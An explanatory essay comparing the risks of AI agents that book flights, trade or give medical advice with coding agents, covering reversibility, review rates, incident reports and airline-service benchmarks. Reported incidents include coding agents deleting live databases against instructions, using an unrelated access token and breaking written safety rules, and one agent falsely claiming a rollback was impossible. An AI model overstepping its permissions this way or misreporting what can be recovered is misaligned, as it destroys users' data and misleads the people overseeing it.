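# Trust in AI agents that book flights, trade or give medical advice, compared with agents that write code

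## What changes when an agent's output takes effect without review

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, buying a ticket or placing an order. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, analyzed about a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from the company's customers and found that nearly half were for software engineering. Finance, customer service and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most. So most of what people know about relying on agents comes from agents that write code.

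Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in a payroll program. The agent edits a copy of the code and proposes a change. Automated tests run on it, a colleague reads it, and the payroll program stays the same until somebody accepts the change. Suppose a traveler asks another agent to book a flight to Denver on the 14th. The agent buys a ticket for the 15th, and the airline has the money before anyone has checked the booking.

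In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish augmentation, in which a person reviews the agent's output, from automation, in which the output takes effect without review. They credit human review with the wide adoption of coding assistants "despite imperfect reliability". They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable working alone.

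Coding agents can also take actions that take effect without review. Rabanser and colleagues also cite the coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database against instructions. A coding agent with access to live data can cause harm before anyone checks its work, just as an agent that buys plane tickets can. An AI travel agent that only drafts an itinerary gives the user a chance to review it first, as a coding agent does when it proposes a bug fix.

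Agents that write code and agents that book flights differ in their trust model, meaning the assumptions about who or what is relied on for which actions, under which checks, and who bears the loss when something goes wrong. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about software, where trust depends on who is relying, under what conditions, and the consequences of failure. A programmer relies on tests and a colleague's review at least as much as on the agent, while a traveler relies on the agent and the airline's refund policy.

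### Checking before, repairing after

Review before effect is a check by a person or a program that an output must pass before it changes anything outside the system, such as a test that blocks a faulty code change. Detection delay is the time between an error taking effect and someone noticing it. If the traveler discovers a booking error only on opening the confirmation email nine days later, the detection delay is nine days. Reversibility is how far, at what cost and for how long someone can undo an action. Deleting a file, for instance, is reversible while a backup exists. A compensating action is a second action that makes up for the first without erasing it, such as a refund.

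The idea of compensation comes from database research. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting long database operations into steps T1, T2, ..., Tn and pairing them with compensating steps C1, C2 and so on. If the work stops after step j, the system runs Cj, ..., C2, C1 to make up for the completed steps. In the original example, an airline reservation, T1 reserves a seat. C1 can cancel the reservation by subtracting one from the number of seats sold, but it cannot restore the old number, because other customers may have booked or canceled in the meantime.

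*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop and gets a refund or store credit, depending on the policy. By then the sale may have triggered an order to the supplier, and the shop has to decide separately what to do about that order. Canceling a flight may not bring a full refund, as Microsoft's guide for software architects, *Compensating Transaction pattern*, notes. The guide advises identifying irreversible steps in advance and running them only after all critical checks have succeeded.

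In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) divide reversibility into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the system changes | Act freely |
| Restorable | The user can write back a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen or acted on | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
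| Hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall the consequence or compensate for it | Never act autonomously |

A code change on a private copy is restorable, but a flight booking is compensable at best because the traveler needs the airline's cooperation to cancel it. Rating how reversible an action is takes judgment. When Sufi re-rated 148 tools with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the pair's own draft registry, and 67 were higher.

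### Expected loss per action

A simple formula puts these pieces together:

expected loss per action = p × (1 − d) × h × (1 − r)

Here p is the chance that the agent makes an error, and d is the chance that someone or something catches the error before it takes effect. The harm from an uncaught error is h, in dollars, and r is the share of that harm that the people affected later recover. Rabanser and colleagues use an engineering formula for safety that multiplies the probability of a violation by its expected severity. The formula here splits the probability into p and d and the severity into h and r, so that review and recovery are separate terms.

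The figures below are invented. They hold the error rate at 2% throughout.

| Action | p | d | h | r | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code change | 2% | 0.9 | $1,000 | 0.9 | $0.20 |
| Flight booking | 2% | 0.3 | $600 | 0.5 | $4.20 |
| Crypto transfer | 2% | 0 | $5,000 | 0 | $100 |

In a hypothetical comparison, agents make 1,000 code changes, 1,000 bookings and 1,000 crypto transfers, and 20 of each are wrong. Review stops 18 of the wrong code changes. The other two do $1,000 of damage each, and the team recovers $900 of each, leaving a total loss of $200, or 20 cents per change. Only six of the wrong bookings are caught, and the other 14 cost $300 each after refunds. All 20 wrong transfers go through, and the money is not recovered.

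The booking error does less damage than the coding error ($600 against $1,000), but its expected loss is 21 times as high. The crypto transfer's expected loss is 500 times as high as the coding error's, with a factor of five from the larger sum at stake, ten from the lack of review and ten from the lack of recovery. The same error rate can therefore be acceptable in one use and not in another.

To close the gap through accuracy alone, an agent would have to cut its error rate on crypto transfers from 2% to 0.004%, or one transfer in 25,000, which would bring the expected loss down to 20 cents. Better checks are often cheaper. If a check raised d for the flight booking from 0.3 to 0.9, the expected loss would drop from $4.20 to $0.60, so the check is worth having if it costs less than $3.60 per booking.

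*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses of agents into risk tiers by likely consequence. It places code deployment in the same tier as managing financial accounts, "significant but recoverable", and healthcare in the tier for irreversible harm. The word "deployment" explains the apparent conflict with the table above. Once a code change is live, it is past the point of review, and a mistake in it looks much more like a mistaken payment.

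### Why recovery shrinks with delay

The formula treats r as fixed, but r usually falls as detection delay grows. In the flight example, still with invented figures, the expected loss is $0.84 if the traveler spots the wrong date the same evening and gets 90% back. With an equally reliable agent, the expected loss is $8.40 if the traveler finds out at the airport and gets nothing back.

An agent's mistake can become harder to undo with delay, because refund windows close, backups expire and other people build on the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi tested the last of these problems with small files that an agent had edited. Restoring the saved copy worked perfectly when nobody had touched the file since, but when a colleague had made a later edit, it erased the colleague's work in every case. A more careful method, which merged the versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's, but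 only if the two had changed different paragraphs. If they had changed the same line, it stopped and left the file alone. With Git, the standard tool for tracking code versions, a routine undo command removed the colleague's later change from the history and left the agent's mistake in place. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular weaknesses, so the results show how delay does damage but give little evidence of how often.

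Catching a mistake late does not always increase the loss. A mistaken crypto transfer is unrecoverable from the first second, so delay adds nothing to it. A mistaken trade may become cheaper to offset after an hour if the price moves the right way.

Delay also links r to d, which the formula treats as independent. Reviewers catch the obvious errors, so the ones they miss tend to be subtle and probably take longer to surface. If code errors that survive review go unnoticed for months, their r might be 0.3 instead of 0.9. The expected loss per change would then be $1.40 instead of $0.20, which is still low but seven times the first estimate.

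### What the formula leaves out

An average can obscure rare, very large losses. Suppose a booking agent also has a one-in-100,000 chance per booking of costing its user $1 million. That adds $10 to the expected loss per booking, and almost no user would ever see it happen, but a company handling a million bookings should expect it about ten times. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score because averaging would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Anthropic's figures need the same caution. Only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. But at that rate, a million calls would include about 8,000 that appeared irreversible. The classifications also came from Anthropic's own AI model, and counting by tool call gives extra weight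 to coding, where one task can take hundreds of small steps.

The formula also covers only one action at a time, while thousands of agents may make the same error at once. At an expected loss of $4.20 each, a thousand bookings have an expected loss of $4,200. If the errors are independent, the actual loss will probably be close to that, with about 14 travelers losing $300 each. If every agent uses the same AI model and reads the same fare page, the errors may all happen together, and so may the failures of the checks. In that case, the most likely result is no loss, but there is a 1.4% chance of losing $300,000 at once. Recovery would probably be harder too, because a thousand people would be asking one airline for refunds on the same day.

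Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance, and more accurate models had more correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) disputes how to interpret such numbers, because estimates of excess agreement can almost vanish depending on the analyst's choices, including how to account for some questions being hard. This dispute matters less for the size of a loss, since a confusing fare page that misleads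 every agent causes the same loss whether the fault lies in shared training data or in the page.

Review also works less well when the reviewer makes the same errors as the agent. Kim and colleagues had AI models grade other models' answers, and the graders overrated models weaker than themselves because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same ones. An AI model that checks another's bookings will therefore probably catch fewer errors than its own accuracy suggests.

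The term r assumes that money can make up for the harm, which is roughly true for a plane ticket but not for lasting harm to health. A patient who takes the wrong dose for a week can get back the price of the pills, and perhaps damages years later, but neither repairs a damaged kidney, and putting a dollar figure on h does not change that.

### Trust and trustworthiness

People decide whether to use an agent by how much they trust it, without working out any of these terms. The standard account of trust in machines, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Lee and See call the behavior that may follow reliance. An older definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's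 actions. *Trust Us* connects the two definitions by treating this willingness as the result of a person weighing the attitude against the perceived risk.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something, and trustworthiness is whether that reliance is warranted. Either can exist without the other. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a stricter test from automation research, under which trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If a traveler trusts a booking agent because it writes charming emails, that trust is unwarranted under this test, even if every booking turns out fine.

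Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what a system can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. Their example of relying too much is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Overtrust therefore means that errors take longer to detect. The opposite failure happened in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

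A person may trust a system for one function and not for another. This matters for agents because trust grows with use, and most of the use so far has been in code. Among users of Anthropic's coding agent, newcomers let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they had not stopped watching. They have learned something about p, at least for code, but they can't use that experience to estimate d, h and r for a plane ticket, which depend on whether anyone checks the booking, what the fare was, and what the airline will refund.

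## Code generation: how errors are caught and undone

Software teams had routines for catching each other's mistakes long before AI, and coding agents mostly work within them. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a payroll program that underpays overtime in weeks with a public holiday.

The agent works on a branch, a separate copy of the code, so nothing it writes there changes anyone's pay. But a branch isolates only the code, so an agent that also has the password to the live payroll database can change salaries directly, bypassing all the later steps.

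When the agent finishes, it opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main version. The pull request contains a diff, a list of every line added or removed. A diff makes it easy to see that the agent edited an unrelated tax file or deleted a failing test. It is less useful for seeing what is missing or how unchanged code will now behave. For example, the fix might count holiday hours as hours worked, which is right for overtime at this company. If another file uses the same total to calculate attendance bonuses, that file does not appear in the diff, so a reviewer may not notice that the bonuses will now count holiday hours too.

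Automated tests then run the new code on made-up employees and compare the results with the correct pay. They catch code that doesn't run and any wrong result that somebody thought to test for. If nobody wrote a test for bonuses in holiday weeks, an error there gets through. Tests that the agent wrote itself are weaker evidence, because if it misread the overtime rule, the code and the test will probably both contain the same mistake.

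Next a colleague reads the diff. Someone who knows the company can catch problems that no test will, such as code that works but applies last year's overtime rule. Reviewers do worse on long changes and on code outside the diff, so this colleague may not think of the bonuses.

If the reviewer approves, somebody merges the change into the main version. On GitHub, the website that hosts much of the world's open software, a team can block merging until the tests pass and a reviewer has approved. An approval covers the code as it was when the reviewer approved it. If someone edits the code afterward, GitHub can cancel the approval, but only if the team has turned on that protection. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a case at a financial technology startup where the protection was off and the approval remained valid after the code changed.

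The company can then release the new version in stages, starting with, say, 100 of its 5,000 employees. This exposes failures that occur only with real data and limits the harm they do. Monitoring software will detect a crash, but it probably won't detect 100 payslips that are each $30 too high, and an accountant might find them only weeks later. Returning to the earlier version, called rollback, takes minutes and fixes next month's pay, but the company still has to recover a total of $3,000 from the 100 employees.

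These steps are possible because people can read code before it runs, test it on a copy of the system and restore an earlier version. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for why programmers were the first to trust agents, and adds that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. A traveler can read a flight booking before paying, but can't test it on a copy of the airline's booking system or get the money back by restoring an earlier version of the airline's records.

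### Does anyone review the changes?

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues measured how often people or AI reviewed 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in fairly popular public projects on GitHub. About 61% received no review. A person took part in reviewing only 16%, and AI reviewers handled the rest alone.

That sounds damning, but the comparison with human programmers changes the picture. Some of the projects also had pull requests by people in the dataset, and there the numbers look like this:

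| Pull requests | No review | AI reviewers only | A person took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all projects (33,596) | 61% | 23% | 16% |
| By agents, shared projects (9,616) | 29% | 41% | 30% |
| By people, shared projects (5,574) | 35% | 35% | 31% |

Within the same projects, people were about as likely to take part in reviewing an agent's work as a colleague's, but their comments differed. About 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on pull requests by people. Reviews by people alone made up 8% of the reviews of agents' work and 25% of the reviews of human work.

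These figures are rough. They understate human involvement by counting an approval without a comment as no review, and overstate it by counting a comment that only says "thanks" as human review. An unreviewed pull request may also never have become part of the product, and a company's payroll team probably has stricter rules than a public project run by volunteers.

*VeeReview* (2026) cites work by Abujadallah and colleagues in which projects rejected 46% of agents' proposed fixes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes research by Ehsani and colleagues in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, from duplicates, and from code that failed to build or pass its tests. Duplicates waste time but endanger no one. A rejection rate is therefore not the share of errors that review catches. It also doesn't count the errors that reviewers missed, so d, the chance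 of catching an error before it takes effect, remains unknown.

Review also takes more work when an AI wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. A workshop study by Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), suggests why. In it, 17 practitioners, most of them software engineers, wrote down what makes it hard to review AI changes that span several files. They sorted their 64 notes into four groups and voted on which groups were dangerous. Trust got 12 of the 17 votes, and lack of control got the other five.

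The participants complained that an agent presents every change with the same confidence, whether it is a risky edit to the payment code or a new label on a button. The reviewer therefore has to read every line with equal care. With a human colleague, the reviewer can ask what the hard part was, or remember that this person is careless with dates.

Seven of the participants then helped design a tool that shows an overview first, then individual files, then small blocks of code. It marks a line as riskier if programmers have rarely changed it, and an AI "judge" flags suspicious parts. In a survey of 43 professionals, 63% expected the tool to reduce their reviewing effort, and 52% expected it to reduce the effort of judging whether code was trustworthy. They had only watched a video of the tool, so the survey doesn't show whether it helps programmers find errors. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues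 discarded 54 of the original 97 responses because an AI appeared to have written them.

The AI judge's designers acknowledge that its verdicts are as hard to examine as the code. The judge may also share the coding agent's blind spots, as Kim and colleagues found when AI models graded each other's answers. It therefore matters whether an AI reviewer can approve changes or only comment on them. *Who Approved This?* reports that Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every pull request inside the company but do not approve them. GitHub's reviewer agent can approve pull requests. If a team treats that approval as sufficient, a change written by one AI system needs only another AI system's approval to be accepted.

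### When the agent has access to live data

Code review cannot catch an action that never passes through a pull request. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was building. SaaStr said the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. It had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters to stop making changes, and had wrongly assumed that the test version used a separate database. Afterward the agent claimed that a rollback was impossible, and SaaStr nearly believed it before recovering the data. SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive offered a refund.

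Replit has since changed the design so that the agent can read a live database but cannot modify it, according to the company's *Development and production databases*. If the agent restructures the test database, Replit flags anything that could remove live data, lets the user try the app on a converted copy, and applies the change only after the user approves.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), by Alexey Grigorev of the online course platform DataTalks.Club, records a later case in more detail, with a timeline of the night of February 26, 2026. Grigorev was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems. Terraform lists the systems it manages in a state file. Terraform's "plan" command shows what it would change, "apply" makes the changes, and "destroy" deletes everything on the list.

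Grigorev had switched computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore started from an empty list of systems, and the agent began creating duplicates of ones that already existed. Grigorev saw the long list of new systems, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. He also copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare it with the new list.

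Grigorev did not notice when the agent replaced the new state file with the old one, which listed the entire course platform. The agent then said it would run "destroy", which would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates with Amazon's tools. At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the rest of the platform and its automatic backups.

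Grigorev discovered the deletion soon afterward, when he checked the site and it was down. Finding it quickly did not help much, because he could not undo it himself. He paid for a support plan that added about 10% to his cloud bill, and Amazon's engineers found a backup that his account did not show. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

This mostly supports the idea that protection comes from the output being a proposal. Terraform's plan shows proposed changes to cloud systems, much as a diff does for code, and Grigorev caught the first mistake by noticing that a list was too long. He writes that delegating the commands to the agent "removed the last safety layer", and he now reads every plan and runs the commands himself. However, the agent did propose the destructive step in a sentence, and Grigorev let it continue because the reasoning sounded logical. The sentence named the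 method but not the systems it would delete, so it gave a reviewer very little chance to spot the problem.

In April 2026 another agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working in a test environment, ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, without realizing that it also allowed deletions. The agent deleted the volume despite its written safety rules.

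Railway, a hosting company, stored the volume. If someone had deleted it from Railway's website, PocketOS would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used Railway's API, where deletion was immediate and could not be undone, as Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Another customer had lost a volume this way eleven days earlier, and a Railway employee called such deletions immediate and permanent in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*.

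Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data from its own disaster backups and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs. The delay does not apply to data erased by a command inside a database. When another customer lost data that way and asked for the help PocketOS got, Railway replied that this was a very different scenario.

Arguably, these are failures of permissions and have little to do with AI. Amazon took this position after the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had disrupted a cloud service for 13 hours. According to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said that any developer tool, or a person, could have caused the same problem. The argument also fits PocketOS, where a token limited to web domains would have blocked the deletion whatever the agent tried. Abdelwahab replies, in effect, that agents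 make loose permissions more dangerous. A person typing a command usually knows why they are typing it and whether the system is live or a test, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift.

### How often agents act without a person

Incidents like these are weak evidence of how common direct action is. The best evidence is still Anthropic's study of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents between late 2025 and early 2026. About 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person.

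The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. Anthropic's model Claude labeled the calls, and when researchers checked its labels by hand, the "no human involvement" labels were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes labeled a call as involving a human when it didn't. At least 27% of the calls, or about 270,000, therefore showed no sign of a person. Someone may have reviewed some of these later in customers' own systems, which Anthropic can't see. People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

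Claude also scored groups of similar calls for risk and autonomy, from 1 to 10.

| Task | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |

Oddly, crypto trading scores lower on risk than fixing a website. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated, and it treats the scores as rough comparisons based on Claude's general judgment, so they are poor evidence that trading agents are safe. The medical score applies to looking up records, which is very different from prescribing a drug.

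The label used to classify 0.8% of calls as apparently irreversible has a similar problem. PocketOS's deletion was reversible from one interface and permanent from another, and a label based on the context of a single call could easily miss that difference. Counting by call also makes irreversible actions look rarer than they are for users. If an agent takes 99 harmless steps and then sends an email it can't recall, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, but the outcome of the task is irreversible.

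Anthropic could follow whole sessions in its own product, Claude Code. Experienced users, who more often let the agent run without approving each action, interrupted it in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic's interpretation is that users shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That seems plausible, but there are other explanations. The product asks for approval by default, so some of the change may just be users eventually changing a setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, and people who distrusted the agent probably stopped using it before they became experienced.

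Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

Watching an agent and interrupting it is a reasonable way to supervise an hour of work on a branch, where a mistake does no harm until someone merges it. It would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was deleted in nine seconds, and it would not stop an agent from buying the wrong ticket, which takes a single call.

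All of this evidence comes from one AI provider and is already becoming outdated. Anthropic later reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### Harm that a rollback cannot repair

Rollback restores the program, but it does not reverse what the program did while the bug was live. The overpaid employees in the payroll example still have to return the money. If a bug exposes customers' home addresses, the company can fix the code the same day, but the addresses stay exposed. A faulty release can also place orders that nobody intended, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital.

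The same goes for deleted data, even when somebody recovers it. The morning after the PocketOS deletion, a Saturday, rental offices had no record of the customers arriving to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping the offices reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered the data, but that could not undo the day's disruption. The offices had not chosen to rely on a coding agent, or even known that one was involved.

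Sometimes there is no complete copy to restore. In July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and the backups held only part of the data, as Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). In October an agent reportedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, and with it hundreds of days of production work, according to TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*.

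Code is easy to undo only until it affects someone. After that, recovery depends on what the program does. A bug in a payroll system is more like a mistaken payment than a bug in a game. Programmers still have the advantage of choosing how many people a new version reaches first, which limited the error in the payroll example to 100 of 5,000 employees. This helps much less with a data leak, because a version that serves 2% of users may still have access to everyone's records. Nearly all the protection against leaks has to come before release, just as a traveler's protection has to come before an agent buys a nonrefundable ticket.

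## Airline-service tests: does an agent get the same task right every time?

An airline can test an agent on invented customers before letting it handle real bookings. The best-known test of this kind is *τ-bench* (pronounced "tau-bench"), which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced at Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

In the airline tasks, the agent works with a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Six of its 13 tools change the database, for example by booking or canceling a flight. The agent gets a written policy on fares, bags, payments and refunds. Another AI model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent can't see.

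Together, the instructions and the policy should leave only one right outcome. In one task, a customer named Mia Li wants the cheapest economy flight from New York to Seattle on May 20, leaving no earlier than 11 a.m., and wants to pay with two travel certificates. The policy allows one certificate per booking. The right outcome is therefore a $255 one-stop trip, with $250 paid from the larger certificate and $5 from Li's credit card.

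When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state and scores the agent 1 or 0. The agent can phrase its messages in any way, but some tasks also require it to tell the customer particular facts, such as a price.

### A change that the fare rules forbid

Suppose a customer with a basic economy ticket asks to fly a day later. The agent asks for the customer's ID and reservation number, looks up the reservation and sees the fare type. The policy forbids changing basic economy flights, but the booking software doesn't enforce that rule, so the change will go through unless the agent follows the policy and refuses.

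The agent should refuse and look for something the policy allows. If the customer booked within the past 24 hours, the agent can offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one, but it must first list the details and get an explicit yes. If the customer booked last week without insurance and the airline hasn't canceled the flight, the agent can't cancel the ticket either, and the database should be unchanged at the end.

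The grade doesn't show why nothing changed, so an agent that crashed at the first message could pass too. An agent that canceled and rebooked without asking the user to confirm could also pass, despite breaking the policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't guarantee that the agent followed every rule.

The answer key may also miss a legitimate way to change a basic economy flight. The policy lets basic economy customers pay for a higher cabin, and it lets economy customers change flights. Read literally, it allows an agent to upgrade the ticket and then change the flight. If the key lists refusal as the correct answer, an agent that does this fails the task.

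### Pass^k

Pass^k is the probability that an agent completes the same task correctly in all k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k equals p^k.

| Success per attempt | All eight attempts succeed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

To estimate pass^k, testers run each task several times, calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, and average that share over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs of a task, 28 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so pass^2 for that task is 62%.

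The simple formula, which raises the average success rate to the eighth power, underestimates pass^8 when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose one agent has a 95% chance on every task, while another always succeeds on 95 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other five. Both average 95%, but pass^8 is 66% for the first agent and 95% for the second. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, averaged 61% on the retail tasks. The formula gives a pass^8 of 2%, but the measured value was about 25% because the model got some tasks right nearly every time.

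The 2% figure is the chance that GPT-4o correctly handles eight randomly chosen tasks from eight customers, calculated by raising its average success rate to the eighth power. A traveler who gives an agent eight different errands over a year is closer to this situation than to asking for the same thing eight times.

Failures concentrated in a few tasks are also easier to manage. If an agent always fails on partly used tickets, the airline can escalate those cases to a human. It can't do that when any customer's request might fail.

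### Scores in 2026 and faulty tasks

GPT-4o had the best airline score in the original experiments of June 2024, at 35%. As of November 20, 2026, GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* leaderboard, which uses a later version of the airline test, with 80%. OpenAI had released much newer models by then, so this score is weak evidence of what the best agents can do. OpenRouter, which routes requests to AI models, uses the test mainly to compare the companies that host them.

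Errors in the test may explain some of the remaining failures. Rabanser and colleagues report that Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. According to the Princeton leaderboard *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights against the policy. Some tasks were impossible because they involved dates in the past. An agent that followed the policy could therefore get a zero on these tasks.

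Princeton dropped the 24 tasks and kept 26. Sierra instead repaired tasks, using corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others, according to its March 2026 *τ³-Bench* announcement. *MAD-OPD* (2026) counts more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks. Scores from before and after these corrections aren't comparable. Princeton also removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's example file contained test tasks, according to the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard.

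Sierra has added harder tests. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) gave the simulated customer tools too, so the agent had to guide the customer through fixing a phone problem, and scores dropped significantly. In a banking test added in 2026, the agent must find the relevant rules in 698 documents. Sierra reported that GPT-5.2, the best model at the test's launch, passed 25.5% of tasks on one try but only 9.3% on all four tries (pass^4). By May the best single-try score had risen to 37.4%, according to Barres.

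### Consistency on easy questions

Much newer models still have trouble with consistency, even on far simpler tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants, the five averaged 86%. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

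Models probably fail at easy questions less often than these numbers suggest, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong. The exam also involves no tools or bookings. But 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, which matters for some booking agents. τ-bench supplies flight data as text, while an agent that uses an airline's website through screenshots has to read dates off a calendar and seats off a map.

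### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 clean airline tasks and on GAIA, a test of web research and file handling. They ran each task five times and calculated twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | What the measures cover | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, steps and cost | Outcomes vary for all models, and smaller models often do as well as larger ones |
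| Robustness | Whether performance survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded requests | Most models cope with the failures and format changes, but many stumble on rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate and is higher when it succeeds | The match has improved, but on GAIA the confidence is no better at singling out failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm that does | Recent models break fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

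Overall reliability improved only a little over the two years, moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Agents' trouble with reworded requests is a problem for customer service, since a customer can't know that "cancel my subscription" works better than "end my plan".

The confidence results are less useful for purchases than for code. Rabanser and colleagues waited until each agent had finished the task before asking how confident it was. If a coding agent reports low confidence, a reviewer can look more carefully before merging the change, but a booking agent would already have bought the ticket.

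The measure closest to pass^k is outcome consistency. For each task it is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed. A bad agent can therefore be very consistent. One agent on the Princeton leaderboard succeeded only 32% of the time but scored 0.69 for consistency. The average success rate and the consistency score together give pass^2, calculated here for the leaderboard's top three agents.

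| Average success | Outcome consistency | Pass^2 |
|---|---|---|
| 83.1% | 0.77 | 76% |
| 80.8% | 0.65 | 70% |
| 78.5% | 0.50 | 63% |

The averages are less than five points apart, but the pass^2 values are 13 points apart. With only 26 tasks, each task counts for almost four points, so these differences are rough.

### Why a coding agent can try again

For code, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent with a 60% chance of success on each independent attempt has a pass@8 of 99.9%, but its pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts succeed, is only 1.7%.

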